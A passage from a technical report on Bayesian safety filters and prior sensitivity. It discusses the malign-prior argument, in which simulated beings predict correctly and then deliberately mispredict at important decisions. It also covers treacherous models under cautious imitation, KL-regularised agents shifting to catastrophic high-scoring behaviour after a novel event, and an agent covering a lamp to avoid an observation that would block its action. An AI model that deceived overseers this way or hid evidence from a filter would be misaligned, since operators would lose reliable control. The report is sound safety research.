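4. They work out which parts of their world a short program would most likely read as output. There they broadcast the data that a decision-maker in some other universe is observing.
5. They broadcast correctly until an important decision comes up, then send whatever serves their own goals.
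6. The program that simulates them is shorter than the honest program, or at least not much longer.

Most of the dispute is about premise 6. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and also the place in it where the data come from, such as a particular camera on a particular planet. The beings have to find that place too, but they ignore almost all the alternatives because they care only about places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a description language that favours the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the beings' weight by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. The beings' program also has to specify their own physics, so the net gain could be smaller or negative.

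### Objections and replies

One objection is that a program that predicts well and later mispredicts on purpose must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program doesn't have to specify the change separately, because it follows from the beings' goals, just as their correct predictions do.

Another objection is that simulating other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the beings could spend on things they value directly. Xu replies that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilisations will have computing power to spare. Designers could also penalise long running times, as the speed prior does. That should lower the weight of programs in which life has to evolve before any useful output appears, but a universe with very fast beings might still outweigh the true theory. A strict time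 limit would probably also exclude an exact simulation of our universe, and with it the true theory.

The objection that the simulations would take too much computation also assumes that the danger comes only from running them in full. But in a long review posted below Xu's essay, the reviewer argues that any sufficiently capable system could reach the same conclusion by reasoning about which universes are likely to simulate it, provided that it prefers simple explanations and its theories refer directly to its own observations. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) likewise treats Solomonoff's method as inessential.

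The beings also don't know which universal machine the decision-maker uses, and they can't learn from inside their world how the program turns that world into output. But the argument still works if most of them guess wrong. If one civilisation in a thousand guesses correctly, the successful ones lose only about 10 bits of weight, and they can broadcast in many places at once. Xu suggests making the guess harder by using detailed historical data to pick the machine. The beings would then have to simulate that history precisely to identify the machine, though some civilisations might manage to do so.

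Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue against premise 6. A program could draw from whatever range of important and exploitable worlds the beings choose from, without simulating any beings. It would get the same 30 to 40 bits and never mispredict on purpose. Cohen and Hutter argue that this program is shorter than the malign one, which also has to produce beings who will spend resources on a scheme whose success they can never verify. They add that if the malign explanation were shorter, we should believe it about our own lives.

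A defender can reply that "important decision" may take a lot of code to define, whereas beings who evolve from simple physics acquire the concept without anyone coding it. A similar thought partly changed the mind of Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth had rejected the argument because the beings' program must locate our planet just as the honest one must. Wyeth now thinks that the beings do most of this locating without extra bits in their program, by looking only at planets with decision-makers. The comparison then depends on whether the beings' physics takes more bits than a pointer to our planet, and Wyeth finds the answer unclear.

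Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The beings' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, contain a lot of computing power and have inhabitants who care about other universes. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so opportunities for a well-timed error become rare, and a predictor should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation, though this could take many years.

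I find no way to settle premise 6 without fixing a language.

Xu reports that the Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the language. The longest version is 720 bits longer than the shortest, which is many times the 30 to 40 bits that the beings gain by being selective. A language with short words for our physics would favour the truth by a similar margin, but designers who don't yet know the true theory can't be sure they have chosen such a language.

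### What a cautious filter can tolerate

Suppose that the malign programs together have 2 to the power G times the prior weight of the true theory, so that G is their advantage in bits. As long as they predict as well as the truth, the data never change that ratio. Once every other theory has dropped out, the posterior of the truth is

1 ÷ (1 + 2 to the power G)

If the malign programs all rank above the truth, the α rule keeps the truth in the plausible set only when α is small enough to offset their advantage. With an α of 0.001, the limit is an advantage of just under 10 bits, and with an α of 10⁻¹⁴ it is about 46 bits.

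As long as the truth stays in the set, malign programs cannot make a dangerous action look safe, because the filter uses the highest harm estimate. If the filter used the posterior average instead, malign programs with a 30-bit advantage over the truth would practically determine its estimate.

However, a malign program in the plausible set can block any action by falsely predicting disaster, just as a dogmatic theory can. If the beings wanted a plant to explode, they could make the program predict harm from opening the only valve that would relieve the pressure.

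### The imitation theorem and the 2021 debate

Cohen and colleagues' imitating agent has the same protection, but it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action instead of the highest harm estimate. As long as the true model is in the set, a treacherous model cannot make the agent do something the demonstrator would never do. It can only make the models' predictions differ, which leads the agent to ask for help.

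The theorem limits how often this happens. If p is the prior of the true model, the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most

number of actions × α⁻³ × (24/p + 12)

With two actions, p = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit is nearly five trillion. Since α must be smaller than p, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/p⁴. A companion result shows that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the agent, although the proven limit on their probability under the agent shrinks slowly as the events become rarer.

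Cohen presented this work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title refers to the danger that training selects a model with goals of its own. In a comment on the post, one critic pointed out that if each bad model errs at a different moment, the agent may have to make roughly one request per bad model. The number of requests then grows as 1/p, and p could be astronomically small.

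Cohen replied that ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong models. After that, the number of requests would depend on the ratio of treacherous weight to true weight, which is 2^G. Another participant sketched an algorithm for deterministic models in which the number of requests grows roughly with this ratio, plus a logarithmic term. The critic accepted the sketch and expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio if humans behave randomly.

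| Malign advantage G | Largest α that keeps the truth | Requests for help, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03 | 32 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 billion |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10³⁰ |

The last row would not have surprised the critic, because if models are a trillion bits long, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was that G is negative. A treacherous model has to compute the truth before computing when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter model by itself.

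The critic answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can search for a long one and then run it. Cohen's argument would have to show that designers can always extract the search without the treachery. The critic regarded this as the central problem, and the debate did not resolve it.

The participants also disagreed about timing. Treacherous models could cause the most trouble by erring at different times, but wearing out the humans would help only the other models, not the one that errs early. Waiting for the true model to drop out of the set is not a reliable strategy either, because the supermartingale argument shows that this is unlikely ever to happen if α is small enough.

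### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train an agent to pursue a goal while penalising it for straying from a trusted policy. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, or relative entropy, between the agent's policy and the trusted one. If the trusted policy never takes an action, an agent with a finite penalty never takes it either.

In practice the agent stays close to a model that imitates the trusted humans, which weakens the protection. Suppose the humans never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the humans is infinite.

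Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior can leave a great deal of room for such behaviour. Take any event that has never happened before. For every program that models the humans, the prior also contains an altered program that makes the same predictions until the event, and then predicts behaviour that scores almost as high as possible on the agent's goal. The altered program is longer by at most

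K(goal) + K(event) + K(number) + d

bits. The number is the target score multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, which the program needs in order to search for a suitable policy. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

Data from before the event fit the altered programs and the originals equally well, so the altered ones keep their share of the weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can adopt the high-scoring behaviour and continue it for any length of time, for a total penalty of about that many bits. If the goal is slightly wrong and near-perfect scores require something catastrophic, the penalty may not prevent it, even if no human would ever do it.

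More demonstrations barely help. They use up simple events, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

Every term in the sum depends on the description language. Changing the universal machine can change each of the three complexities by up to the length of an interpreter, so an 800-bit interpreter could change their total by up to 2,400 bits. The constant d is also a code length, so it changes too. A language with no short way to express the goal would raise the bound, but the bound is only an upper limit on the agent's penalty for the behaviour, so raising it does not prove that the penalty works. In every language, some future events will be simple to describe.

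Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one from the imitation theorem. If the true model is in the set, an agent that stays within a given penalty of the cautious imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same penalty of the humans. Sometimes no action will satisfy the limit, so the agent must be free to refuse and ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

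The guarantee again requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the true model. If malign programs had an advantage of 30 bits and δ were 0.1, a designer who started from the posterior after a long period of demonstrations would need α below about one in ten billion. Every model above that cut-off could block an action, and the agent would ask for help whenever any of their predictions differed enough.

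## Measuring how far a verdict depends on the prior

A designer who can't justify a single prior can still calculate how far the prior would have to change to reverse the filter's verdict on an action. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers they give. If the range is narrow, it matters little which prior in the class is right.

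Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993) traces the idea to I. J. Good and credits James Berger with reviving it in 1984. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes one of Berger's assumptions, that nobody can ever state a prior exactly, especially in a finite amount of time. Much of the work since then has been about which class of priors to use. A small class may leave out priors that a sensible person could hold, while a very large one can let the posterior probability range from 0 to 1.

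### When part of the prior may be anything

Peter Huber studied one of the simplest classes in 1973. The analyst keeps most of the reference prior and lets a share ε of it be anything:

new prior = (1 − ε) × reference prior + ε × q

Here q can be any prior at all, and the class contains every mixture of this form. This is called ε-contamination.

The range of answers takes only a few steps to derive. Let P be the posterior probability of a burst under the reference prior, and let Z be the probability that the reference prior gave to the data. To push the probability of a burst as high as possible, q should put all its weight on a single theory, the one that fits the data best among those that predict a burst. If its likelihood is L₁, Bayes' rule gives

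highest posterior = ((1 − ε) × Z × P + ε × L₁) ÷ ((1 − ε) × Z + ε × L₁)

To push the probability down, q should back the best-fitting theory that predicts no burst. If its likelihood is L₀, the result is

lowest posterior = ((1 − ε) × Z × P) ÷ ((1 − ε) × Z + ε × L₀)

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives the same formulas in a more general notation.

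In one of Sivaganesan's examples, a child takes an intelligence test. Scores vary around the child's true ability with a standard deviation of 10, and the prior for ability is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If the child scores 115, the probability that their ability is above 100 is about 89 per cent. With ε at 0.1, the formulas above give a range of 82 to 92 per cent for this probability. Sivaganesan narrows the range to 89 to 91 per cent by allowing only priors with a single peak and a median of 100.

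The range widens when the data conflict with the prior. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, also with ε at 0.1, the reference prior gives an interval a posterior probability of 95 per cent. The range is 94.5 to 95.1 per cent when the observation lies near the centre of the prior, and 86.1 to 96.3 per cent when it lies three times as far from the centre.

In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) also studied choosing the prior in the class that makes the data most probable. This method can't help with the valve, because S and H make the data equally probable.

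### Tipping points for the valve

The valve calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report. Suppose q can divide its weight between S and H in any way. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the likelihoods cancel, and the posterior of H can be anywhere from (1 − ε) × P to (1 − ε) × P + ε.

In language A, H has a posterior of 1/65, so the α rule at 0.05 permits the action. The rule blocks it once (1 − ε)/65 + ε reaches 0.05, at an ε of about 3.5 per cent. In language B, H has a posterior of 1/3, so the same rule blocks the action. It permits the action only if (1 − ε)/3 drops below 0.05, which requires an ε above 85 per cent.

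A filter could report this tipping point with every verdict. An operator would then see that the permission in language A depends on the last few per cent of the prior, and could ask an engineer to look at the pipe before opening the valve. Medical statisticians already report tipping points, which they find by changing the prior step by step until a trial's conclusion changes. According to *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that companies submit prior sensitivity analyses with Bayesian trials of medical devices.

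The limit on ε differs between permissions and blocks. Under the α rule, an ε as large as α is enough to overturn any permission, because q could assign that whole share to one disaster theory and push it over the cut-off. A tipping point of 3.5 per cent is therefore fairly high for a permission at α = 0.05, but it would be very low for a block.

Tipping points can also show that a verdict depends on how the language lists a hazard. When language B divided H into sixteen variants, the α rule permitted the action even though hypotheses with a third of the weight predicted a burst. The rule stops permitting it at an ε of only 1.4 per cent.

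### Languages within a few bits of each other

ε-contamination is a natural way to model the worry that a small part of the prior is completely wrong. A change of language works differently, since it may lengthen or shorten every description by a few bits and so multiplies all the weights. The density-ratio class, which DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced in 1981, fits this case better. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit for the weight of each theory. The class contains every prior that results from choosing weights within these limits and rescaling them to add up to 1. For a finite list, *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the same class through limits on the odds between events.

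Suppose the length of every theory's description in another language is within c bits of its length in the reference language. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, each one is then within a factor of 2^c of its reference value, so all such languages give priors in one density-ratio class. The ratio between two theories' weights can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c).

In language A, H is 6 bits longer than S. The α rule at 0.05 switches at a gap of 4.25 bits, so if the gap narrowed by 1.75 bits, the rule would no longer permit the action. A language that makes S one bit longer and H one bit shorter narrows the gap by 2 bits, which is enough. If each description length can differ from its value in language A by up to one bit, the posterior of H ranges from 0.4 to 5.9 per cent. If each can differ by up to three bits, it ranges from 0.02 to 50 per cent.

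The table gives both kinds of tipping point.

| Language and rule | Verdict | Share ε that reverses it | Relative shift that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, α rule at 0.05 | permit | 3.5% | 1.75 bits |
| A, α rule at 0.01 | block | 35% | 0.63 bits |
| A, posterior average | permit | 4.0% | 1.9 bits |
| A, maximising rule | block | 93% | 3.8 bits |
| B, α rule at 0.05 | block | 85% | 3.25 bits |
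| B with sixteen variants, α rule at 0.05 | permit | 1.4% | 0.75 bits |
| C, α rule at 0.05 | permit | 5.0% | 7.75 bits |

The two measures can rank the fragility of verdicts differently. In language A, the block at α = 0.01 looks firm by the first measure, because 35 per cent of the prior would have to be replaced to dilute the weight of H from 1/65 to 1/100. But that is a reduction by a factor of only 1.54, so the block is the most fragile verdict in the table under a change of language. In language C, adding 5 per cent of weight to H would reverse the permission, but a new language would have to change the odds by a factor of more than 200 to do so. A report to the operator should therefore include both numbers, the first to show the danger of an overlooked theory and the second to show how much the verdict depends on the choice of language.

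The density-ratio class is also convenient to update, as *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes. If the priors form such a class, so do the posteriors, and the posterior limits are the prior limits multiplied by the likelihood. Each theory's ratio of upper to lower limit stays the same however much data comes in. An analyst can therefore calculate the limits once and update them like ordinary weights.

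Designers can't determine how large c should be from the class or from this property. The invariance theorem allows a c of hundreds of bits, and with a c that large, the posterior of H could be almost anything between 0 and 1. Designers also can't use the class to detect a missing theory, such as corrosion when the language has no term for it.

### What a slope misses

Calculating a whole range can be expensive, so statisticians often calculate a slope instead. Local sensitivity is the rate at which an answer changes when the prior begins to move away from the reference. For a small ε, the highest posterior of a burst rises at the rate

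(L₁ ÷ Z) × (1 − P)

An analyst can also measure the rate with respect to the logarithm of a theory's weight, which suits changes in description length. This rate equals a posterior covariance, so samples from one posterior are enough to estimate it. *POSCOSEA* (Ohkubo and Iba, 2026) bases a fast sensitivity analysis on this covariance.

A slope is accurate only for small changes. In language A, the posterior of H initially rises by about 0.0105 for each bit that H gains on S. At that rate, H would need 3.3 bits to reach the cut-off of 0.05, but it actually needs 1.75 because the curve gets steeper as the posterior rises.

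The slope is useless for the α rule's own harm estimate, which is 0.001 until H enters the plausible set and then jumps to 0.9. In language A the slope is exactly zero, so the verdict looks perfectly robust even though a shift of less than 2 bits would reverse it.

The slope with respect to ε can also be very large because it contains the factor 1/Z. Z shrinks as data accumulate, since any particular long sequence of observations is improbable. Gustafson and Wasserman found in 1995 that local sensitivity can grow without limit as the number of observations increases. Sprungk proves that if the likelihood never exceeds 1, the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

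This is consistent with the theorems in which the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate. Sprungk explains that those theorems assume the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. If the theories form a continuum and the prior spreads its weight smoothly over them, a tiny change to the prior can remove all the weight close to the truth, and the posteriors from the original and changed priors then converge on different theories. On a filter's list, where each theory has its own weight, removing the true theory takes a change as large as its prior weight, which may itself be tiny.

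ε-contamination can greatly exaggerate how far a verdict depends on the prior. Suppose a gauge reads high on 10 of 100 openings, and S and H both gave a high reading a 10 per cent chance at each opening. The exact sequence had a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ under each theory. After seeing the readings, someone writes down a theory that predicts exactly this sequence, followed by a burst, so its likelihood is 1. If q may contain that theory, an ε of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to turn the permission in language A into a block.

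The theory gets this advantage from hindsight. In a language fixed before the readings, describing such a sequence takes about 47 bits on average, even in the best code, so the theory's lower prior weight cancels its gain in likelihood. For a tipping-point report, designers should let q include only theories already on the filter's list when the data arrived.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan show an extreme form of this sensitivity in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013). Two people who use almost identical models and see the same data can reach opposite conclusions, however much data they have. The proofs are in a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013).

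One of the theorems concerns small errors in a model. A statistician has a family of data distributions, a prior over them and a quantity to estimate, such as the chance that a reading exceeds a limit. Each distribution may shift by a small distance r, measured by total variation or the weaker Prokhorov distance. The main condition is that the probability of a reading in any small interval shrinks to zero with the interval's width, at a rate that holds across the whole family, which is true of most models with continuous measurements. Then for every r, however small, once the readings are precise enough, the range of posterior estimates covers every value that was possible under the original prior.

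Their simplest example has a single observation, recorded as almost exactly ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. Model a is a family of smooth curves with a parameter between 0 and 1, and under a uniform prior the posterior estimate of the mean is ½. Model b is the same, except that every curve with a parameter below 0.999 has a very narrow gap around ½, where its probability density falls to a billionth of its former value. The remaining curves put nearly all their weight close to 1. The observation falls in the gap, so it practically eliminates every curve that has one, and the estimate of the mean rises to nearly 1. The two models differ by no more than a small multiple of the gap's width.

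Another theorem drops the reference prior and assumes that the statistician knows only finitely many facts about the prior. For example, the statistician might know only that the prior makes the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 uniformly distributed. Under every such prior, the estimated mean is ½ before any data. After a single observation recorded to within a millionth, the highest estimate among these priors is at least 0.90. Fixing more features, such as the spread of the distribution, only increases the precision the observation needs to have this effect.

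Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. In one calculation, before the data are seen, the distributions in the class give a probability of at most 0.5 that a reading exceeds ¾. If all of them must give the data the same probability, this upper limit stays at 0.5, but nothing can be learned from the data. If those probabilities may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 in either direction, the limit rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. Small tolerances also accumulate, so if the probability of each observation is uncertain by 10 per cent, the limit reaches 0.99 after 25 observations.

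### How much this matters for a filter

One objection is that nobody would choose a prior with a gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that robust Bayesian analysis always searches for the worst prior after the data are in, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also answer the complaint that such priors look unrealistic, arguing that these priors aren't isolated cases because the number of ways to construct them grows with the number of observations.

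The answer is a fair point about robust Bayesian analysis, but a filter has some protection if its description language is fixed in advance. It takes about 20 bits just to specify where a gap of width one in a million is, so a simplicity prior gives little weight to each theory with such a gap. Designers lose this protection if they revise the language after seeing the data.

Sprungk explains why brittleness doesn't contradict the ordinary stability results. Owhadi and colleagues treat two models as close if they give nearly the same probabilities to events in general. Such models can still differ by a huge factor in the probability they give the observed data, which is the only probability Bayes' rule uses from each model. If closeness instead requires similar probabilities for every possible dataset, averaged over the prior, the posteriors stay close too.

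Brittleness also largely disappears when there are few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. After ten heads in a row, the probability of having drawn the odd coin is 0.91, and slightly wrong assumptions about the number of coins or their fairness barely change it. A statistician can create such a situation by rounding continuous readings. The statistician David Rohde suggested this in the comments on *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference: An Update* (2015), by Owhadi and Scovel. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that it works if the rounding is coarse enough, with some loss in the ability to converge on the truth.

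*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) proposes a related remedy. It conditions on a less precise event than the exact data, so that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the posterior. In an important case, this amounts to raising the likelihood to a power below 1, as in the tempered posterior. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) still described whether coarsening works in general as an open question. Coarsening can't help choose between S and H inside the tested range, because their likelihood ratio there is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power.

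*Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) shows, without relying on hindsight, that an arbitrarily small change in the prior can determine whether the posterior ever converges to the truth. In the corroded pipe example, the filter ends up permitting the wider opening if the prior includes no corrosion theory. If the designers give that theory one millionth of the prior, it gains about 0.003 bits on S with each reading, and after roughly 5,000 readings the α rule at 0.05 blocks the wider opening.

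In the same comments, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that such results needn't worry anyone, because a sensible person would never give zero weight to a region that might contain the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for a model that contains the truth and has a bounded range of parameters, but replied that if the model leaves out the truth, even a smooth and reasonable prior is not robust. Hennig's advice is sound for a filter but hard to follow, because designers can't give weight to a hazard that their description language doesn't express.

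### Calculating sensitivity in practice

The standard way to estimate a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of samples from it. Repeating this for every alternative prior takes a lot of computing time, so several recent methods reuse the original samples instead.

Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, reweight existing samples to calculate how a new prior changes the probability each model gives the data. In a cosmological example, this took up to 6,000 times less computation than fitting the models again, and the results agreed with full recalculations. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) needs one additional model fit to show how the evidence for one hypothesis over another varies across a range of priors. The method works only if a few numbers can describe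 that range.

*A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (2026) describes a way to find the worst prior in a class. In one example, the structure of the problem reduced the number of extreme combinations to consider from 2¹⁴ = 16,384 to 28, so the search added negligible time to the 15 seconds that MCMC took. Even the worst prior hardly changed the model's predictions, so the choice of prior within the class made little difference in this case.

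These methods make routine checks practical for ordinary statistical models, where a few numbers describe the prior. But a change of description language can alter the weight of every theory separately. Reweighting also can't recover a theory that the sampler never drew. About 15 of 1,000 samples from the posterior in language A would be H, while the same number of samples in language C would have only about a 22 per cent chance of including H at all. An analyst who started from language C would therefore probably miss H and conclude that no nearby language could reverse the permission.

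For a permission, the filter has to search for the most probable theory that predicts harm above C. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search for cautious but plausible theories as an open problem. They suggest training a neural network to propose such theories, so that most of the computation happens before the filter judges an action. The tipping point would then be only as reliable as this search. If the network never proposed a theory that predicts such harm, the permission would look firmer than it is.

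## Deciding with a set of priors

An operator can use a tipping point to see how fragile a verdict is, but the filter still has to give a verdict. If each description length in language A may be off by up to three bits, the estimated harm from opening the valve ranges from about 0.001 to 0.45, which includes the threshold of 0.05. Researchers who study imprecise probability treat such a range as the belief itself and have proposed several rules for acting on it.

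### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets in 1991. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the probability of harm ranges from 0.01 to 0.3, the probability of no harm ranges from 0.7 to 0.99.

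When data arrive, Bayes' rule updates each distribution separately, and any distribution that gave the data a probability of zero drops out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a prior over all the theories, unlike the members of the committee described by Bengio and colleagues, who each believed one theory. Designers who can't choose between languages A, B and C could therefore appoint one member for each.

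Researchers usually require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that this doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two expected values can't be lower than both.

Sets of priors can also explain choices that no single prior can. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn but will pay less to bet on the second urn. With a single prior, the values of the two bets on an urn must add up to $100, so bets of equal value must be worth $50 each, whichever the urn. If the probability of red in the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a cautious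 player values each bet on that urn at $40.

### Rules for choosing

The cautious player is following a rule called Γ-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Economists call the same rule maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive it from conditions on an agent's preferences. Four of these are standard: the preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, which means that an option at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall. The agent must also prefer something to something else. Two further conditions do most of the work:

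- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it still prefers f after a coin toss that may replace either option with the same fixed sum. Ordinary expected utility requires this for any replacement, including an uncertain one.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second urn shows why the replacement has to be a fixed sum. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black wins half the time whatever the mix, so combining these two bets with unknown odds gives a bet with known odds. An agent that meets all the conditions behaves as if it had a convex set of priors and ranked options by their lowest expected utility across that set. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the agent's preferences determine the set uniquely.

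Other rules are less pessimistic than Γ-maximin. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, accepts any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every prior. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three rules reject an option if another is better under every prior, and reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has only one member. Troffaes (2007) also compares them with Γ-maximax in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Γ-maximax picks the option whose expected value is highest when each option is judged by its most favorable prior, so it would be a poor fit for a safety filter.

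Suppose the plant's managers put the probability of H anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and have three options, with payoffs invented for illustration.

| Option | Payoff if S | Payoff if H | Expected payoff | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve now | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Replace the pipe first | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Run at reduced output | 4 | 4 | 4 | Γ-maximin, maximality |

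Γ-maximin chooses reduced output because it is worth 4, while each of the other two options is worth 3 in its worst case. E-admissibility rejects reduced output because, under every prior, at least one of the other options is worth 5 or more. Maximality accepts it because neither of the other options beats it under every prior. If the managers may toss a coin to choose between the other two options, they expect 5 under either theory, and all three rules reject reduced output. Kosoy notes that randomising can improve the worst case but never helps an agent with a single prior.

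A filter can either permit an action or block it. A threshold of 0.05 fits an action that gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 19 if it isn't, since its expected value is 1 − 20 × the probability of harm. Γ-maximin permits the action only if the upper probability of harm is at most 0.05. When the range of probabilities includes values on both sides of the threshold, E-admissibility and maximality accept both permitting and blocking, so they don't choose between them. The filter could add a third verdict for these cases and refer the action to a human.

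Checking actions one at a time can block a combination that is safe, as an example by the philosopher Adam Elga shows. A coin has a completely unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. The expected value of each ranges from −10 to 15, depending on the bias, so an agent that applies Γ-maximin to each bet separately refuses both, although together they pay 5 for certain. Elga concluded that a rational agent needs precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics found a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this. A filter could similarly stop an agent from opening two valves that are dangerous to open singly but safe to open together. Designers could avoid this by letting the agent submit both movements as one plan.

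### Theories or priors

The α rule takes the worst case over the theories within one posterior, while Γ-maximin takes it over priors. Γ-maximin calculates the posterior average of harm under each prior and uses the highest average.

The credal-set filter uses the weights to compute an average under each prior, while the α rule uses the weight of H only to decide whether H passes the cut-off. If the credal set contains the priors from languages A and C, the highest average for the valve is 0.0148, and the filter permits the action. Adding the prior from language B raises the highest average to 0.301, and the filter blocks the action.

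A filter could use both by applying the α rule under every prior in the credal set and taking the highest harm probability that results. This makes the safety theorem easier to apply, although Bengio and colleagues do not discuss the extension. The theorem requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true theory. With a credal set, only one prior has to meet this condition, because the filter takes into account every theory that any of the priors admits. Suppose H is true and δ is 0.1. α would have to be below 0.000024 with language C alone and below 0.0015 with language A alone, but with all three languages in the set it only has to be below 0.033. The drawback is that the filter has to block whatever any one of the languages would block.

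The highest average is still worth calculating because the α rule can miss a hazard that a language splits into many small theories, like the sixteen variants of H in language B. A filter that blocks when either estimate exceeds the threshold would catch such a hazard.

### Evidence that widens the range

More data can also make a credal set less informative. Suppose a cabinet contains two switches. A fair coin toss determined the position of the first. A technician set the second independently of the coin, by an unknown method, so the probability q that it is up could be anything from 0 to 1. The proposed action causes harm if the first switch is up, and the harm threshold is 0.6. Every prior in the set gives harm a probability of 0.5, so the filter permits the action.

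A lamp on the cabinet now shows whether the two switches are in the same position. If it is lit, the probability that the first switch is up becomes

(½ × q) ÷ (½ × q + ½ × (1 − q)) = q

If the lamp is dark, the probability of harm is 1 − q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of harm, whether the lamp is lit or dark. The filter therefore permits the action before anyone looks at the lamp and blocks it afterwards in either case.

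This widening is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that it conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. An agent that wanted its action approved would have a reason to cover the lamp, to prevent the observation that causes the widening.

At a realistic threshold, far less ignorance about q is enough. If the first switch is up with probability 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, the filter permits the action before the lamp is checked and blocks it after either result if q can be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56.

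Defenders of credal sets reply that no member of the committee has reasoned badly. A member who is almost sure that the second switch is up should take a lit lamp as strong evidence that the first is up too, and a member who is sure that the second is down should conclude that the first is also down. Their old disagreement about the second switch becomes a disagreement about the first. The range for a single event also leaves out part of the belief. Before anyone looked at the lamp, the probability that both switches were up already ran from 0 to ½, and a lit lamp and a dark one lead to different sets, even though both sets give the same range for the first switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts these points but still treats dilation as strange.

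The replies explain why the range widens, but they don't help an operator whose filter reverses its decision. The operator can avoid the reversal by applying the filter to a plan before the lamp is visible. The plan "act whatever the lamp shows" has a harm probability of 0.5 under every prior, so the filter permits it, and that decision can stay in place once the lamp is visible.

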